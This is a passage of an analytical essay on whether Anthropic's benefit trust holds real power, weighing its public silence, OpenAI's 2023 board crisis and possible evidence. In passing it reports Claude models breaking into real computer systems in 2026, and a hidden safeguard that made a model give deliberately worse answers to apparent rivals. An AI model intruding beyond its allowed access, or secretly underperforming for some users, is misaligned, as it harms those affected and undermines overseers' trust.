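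The incidents of summer 2026, when Claude models broke into real computer systems, fall between an ordinary year and an open conflict. A working trust might well have made a statement or requested an outside review of the August Risk Report, and the trust apparently did neither. But Anthropic was already planning an independent review of the incidents, so the trustees may have thought the company was doing what they would have asked for. If a working trust would have stayed silent 60% of the time and a weak one 92%, the silence would raise the probability that the trust is weak from 50% to about 61%.

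A correction Anthropic made that summer shows how hard it is to assign credit. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi lists a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter the company sent to Congress. Anthropic had written that the incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration rather than by misaligned goals in the model, and it later walked this back. The correction could have followed a trustee's phone call, public criticism, or complaints from the company's own researchers, and it would look the same in each case.

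As far as outsiders know, none of the three occasions was an open conflict between the trustees and management, so the 75% figure doesn't apply to any of them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board is a good reason to be cautious about treating dramatic action as strong evidence that a body has power, even if silence is weak evidence that it has none.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and did not need investors' permission. The dismissal was a highly visible use of power by a board that was meant to put its mission first.

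Altman was back five days later. The directors had the votes to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its investors and its staff, who held valuable equity, as TIME noted. At least two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then resigned.

Someone who judged OpenAI's board by its public behaviour would have been wrong twice within a week. On 16 November the board looked quiet, and its critics could have called it a rubber stamp. Two days later it looked like the most powerful board in the industry, but by the end of the month other people held most of its seats.

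According to Quartz's *OpenAI drops nonprofit status for $130 billion restructure*, Altman's return ended any pretence that OpenAI would remain a traditional non-profit, and the new board was committed to winning the AI race. The old directors lost their fight, but the non-profit kept considerable formal power over the commercial company.

This might lead Anthropic's trustees to prefer raising a problem privately and early, because openly attacking the chief executive could frighten customers and staff, and they might lose the argument anyway. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was key and that the founders didn't want their company to fall apart. She still thought that something like the OpenAI crisis could happen at Anthropic.

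This makes a working trust more likely to stay silent, even in a conflict, than it is in the invented figures. If 50 of the 100 working trusts stayed silent instead of 30, a trust that stayed silent in a conflict would have a 64% chance of being weak instead of 75%. But timid trustees can use the same lesson as a respectable excuse for never acting.

### What critics and defenders can fairly claim

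The critics are more convincing when they combine the silence with other evidence, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* does well. The paper accepts that Anthropic has made real sacrifices for some of its principles and that the trust gained powers in 2026. But those powers mostly concern the review of existing models. The paper calls the decision to train the next model the one that matters most, and it sees no sign that the trust can stop the company from doing so.

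The essay also argues that customers and investors reward the safety measures they can see. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, clients noticed, but nobody paid the company more for restraint in training that they couldn't observe. If this is right, the trust is most needed where its work would be least visible, and the company has little commercial reason to let it be strict there. The essay supports this with the example of a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which made the model give worse answers to people who seemed to be building a rival system. Outsiders could get this corrected only because Anthropic had described the safeguard in a 319-page document they could read. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later the company made the safeguard visible and apologised.

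If thezvi is right that the trust is not an AI safety body, the trustees may be silent on technical safety because they have no independent opinion to give.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic built the trust to influence its directors' incentives, not to argue with the company in public. On this view, the trust should be judged by how the company behaves. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei listed costly decisions in his answer to Calvin, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological requests very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and putting 5% of the company's stock into a fund for public benefit. Thezvi agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a lot. A company with a weak trust and ordinary executives would probably have made fewer of them.

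This list defends the company well but the trust much less well, because executives who care about safety might have made every one of these decisions without any trustees. Thezvi's summary doesn't attribute any of the decisions to the trust. The list also doesn't help us predict what the trust would do under executives who cared less about safety, which is the situation it exists for.

Some defenders also risk making their claim impossible to test. If they take both silence and speaking out as signs that the trust is working, nothing could count against their claim. Critics have the same problem if they treat every quiet year as proof of weakness and every new power as merely symbolic.

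### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The author of *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* named three findings, any one of which would refute the essay:

- a public charter that keeps the trust's board majority and expressly reserves the authority to halt development
- a safety policy with clear limits that a stranger could check
- a case, after the shares exist, in which Anthropic delays or stops something important and tells its shareholders why

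The charter has largely met the first half of the first condition, but published accounts of the filings mention no express power to halt development. Meeting the third condition would be impressive but might not be evidence of the trust's influence, since management could have made the decision alone. The same difficulty arises in the essay with the government order of June 2026 that took two of Anthropic's models offline. A forced shutdown and a voluntary pause look much the same from outside. To credit the trust with a delay, outsiders would need to know who asked for it and when.

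| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No usable power | The trustees object in writing and the company goes ahead; a small group of insiders can remove the trust's powers | The trustees replace a director over a serious disagreement, and the change lasts |
| Deference | The trustees rarely meet, receive one name for each board seat, and ask few questions | They reject a candidate whom the executives wanted, or commission a critical outside review |
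| Agreement | Trustees' advice, written before a decision, reaches the same conclusion for their own reasons | Drafts or letters show a dispute that the public never heard about |
| Private influence | A dated plan changes soon after the trustees criticise it, and someone on each side confirms why | Former trustees and directors cannot name one plan that changed |
| Deterrence | Executives drop or soften proposals because they expect the trustees to object | Directors say that they never considered what the trustees would think |

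Some of this evidence would be much easier to get than the rest. For example, a former trustee could say that the company once changed a plan on the trust's advice, and would not need to describe the plan. If the trustees used their commentary in Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026) to describe a disagreement with management, it would be much harder to believe that the trust defers to management.

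Deterrence is the hardest to establish, because the best evidence is a proposal that somebody decided not to make. Directors or executives would have to recall such a case honestly, and those still at Anthropic would have an interest in saying that the trust kept them careful. An executive who had left on bad terms and still complained that the trustees had got in the way would be a better witness.
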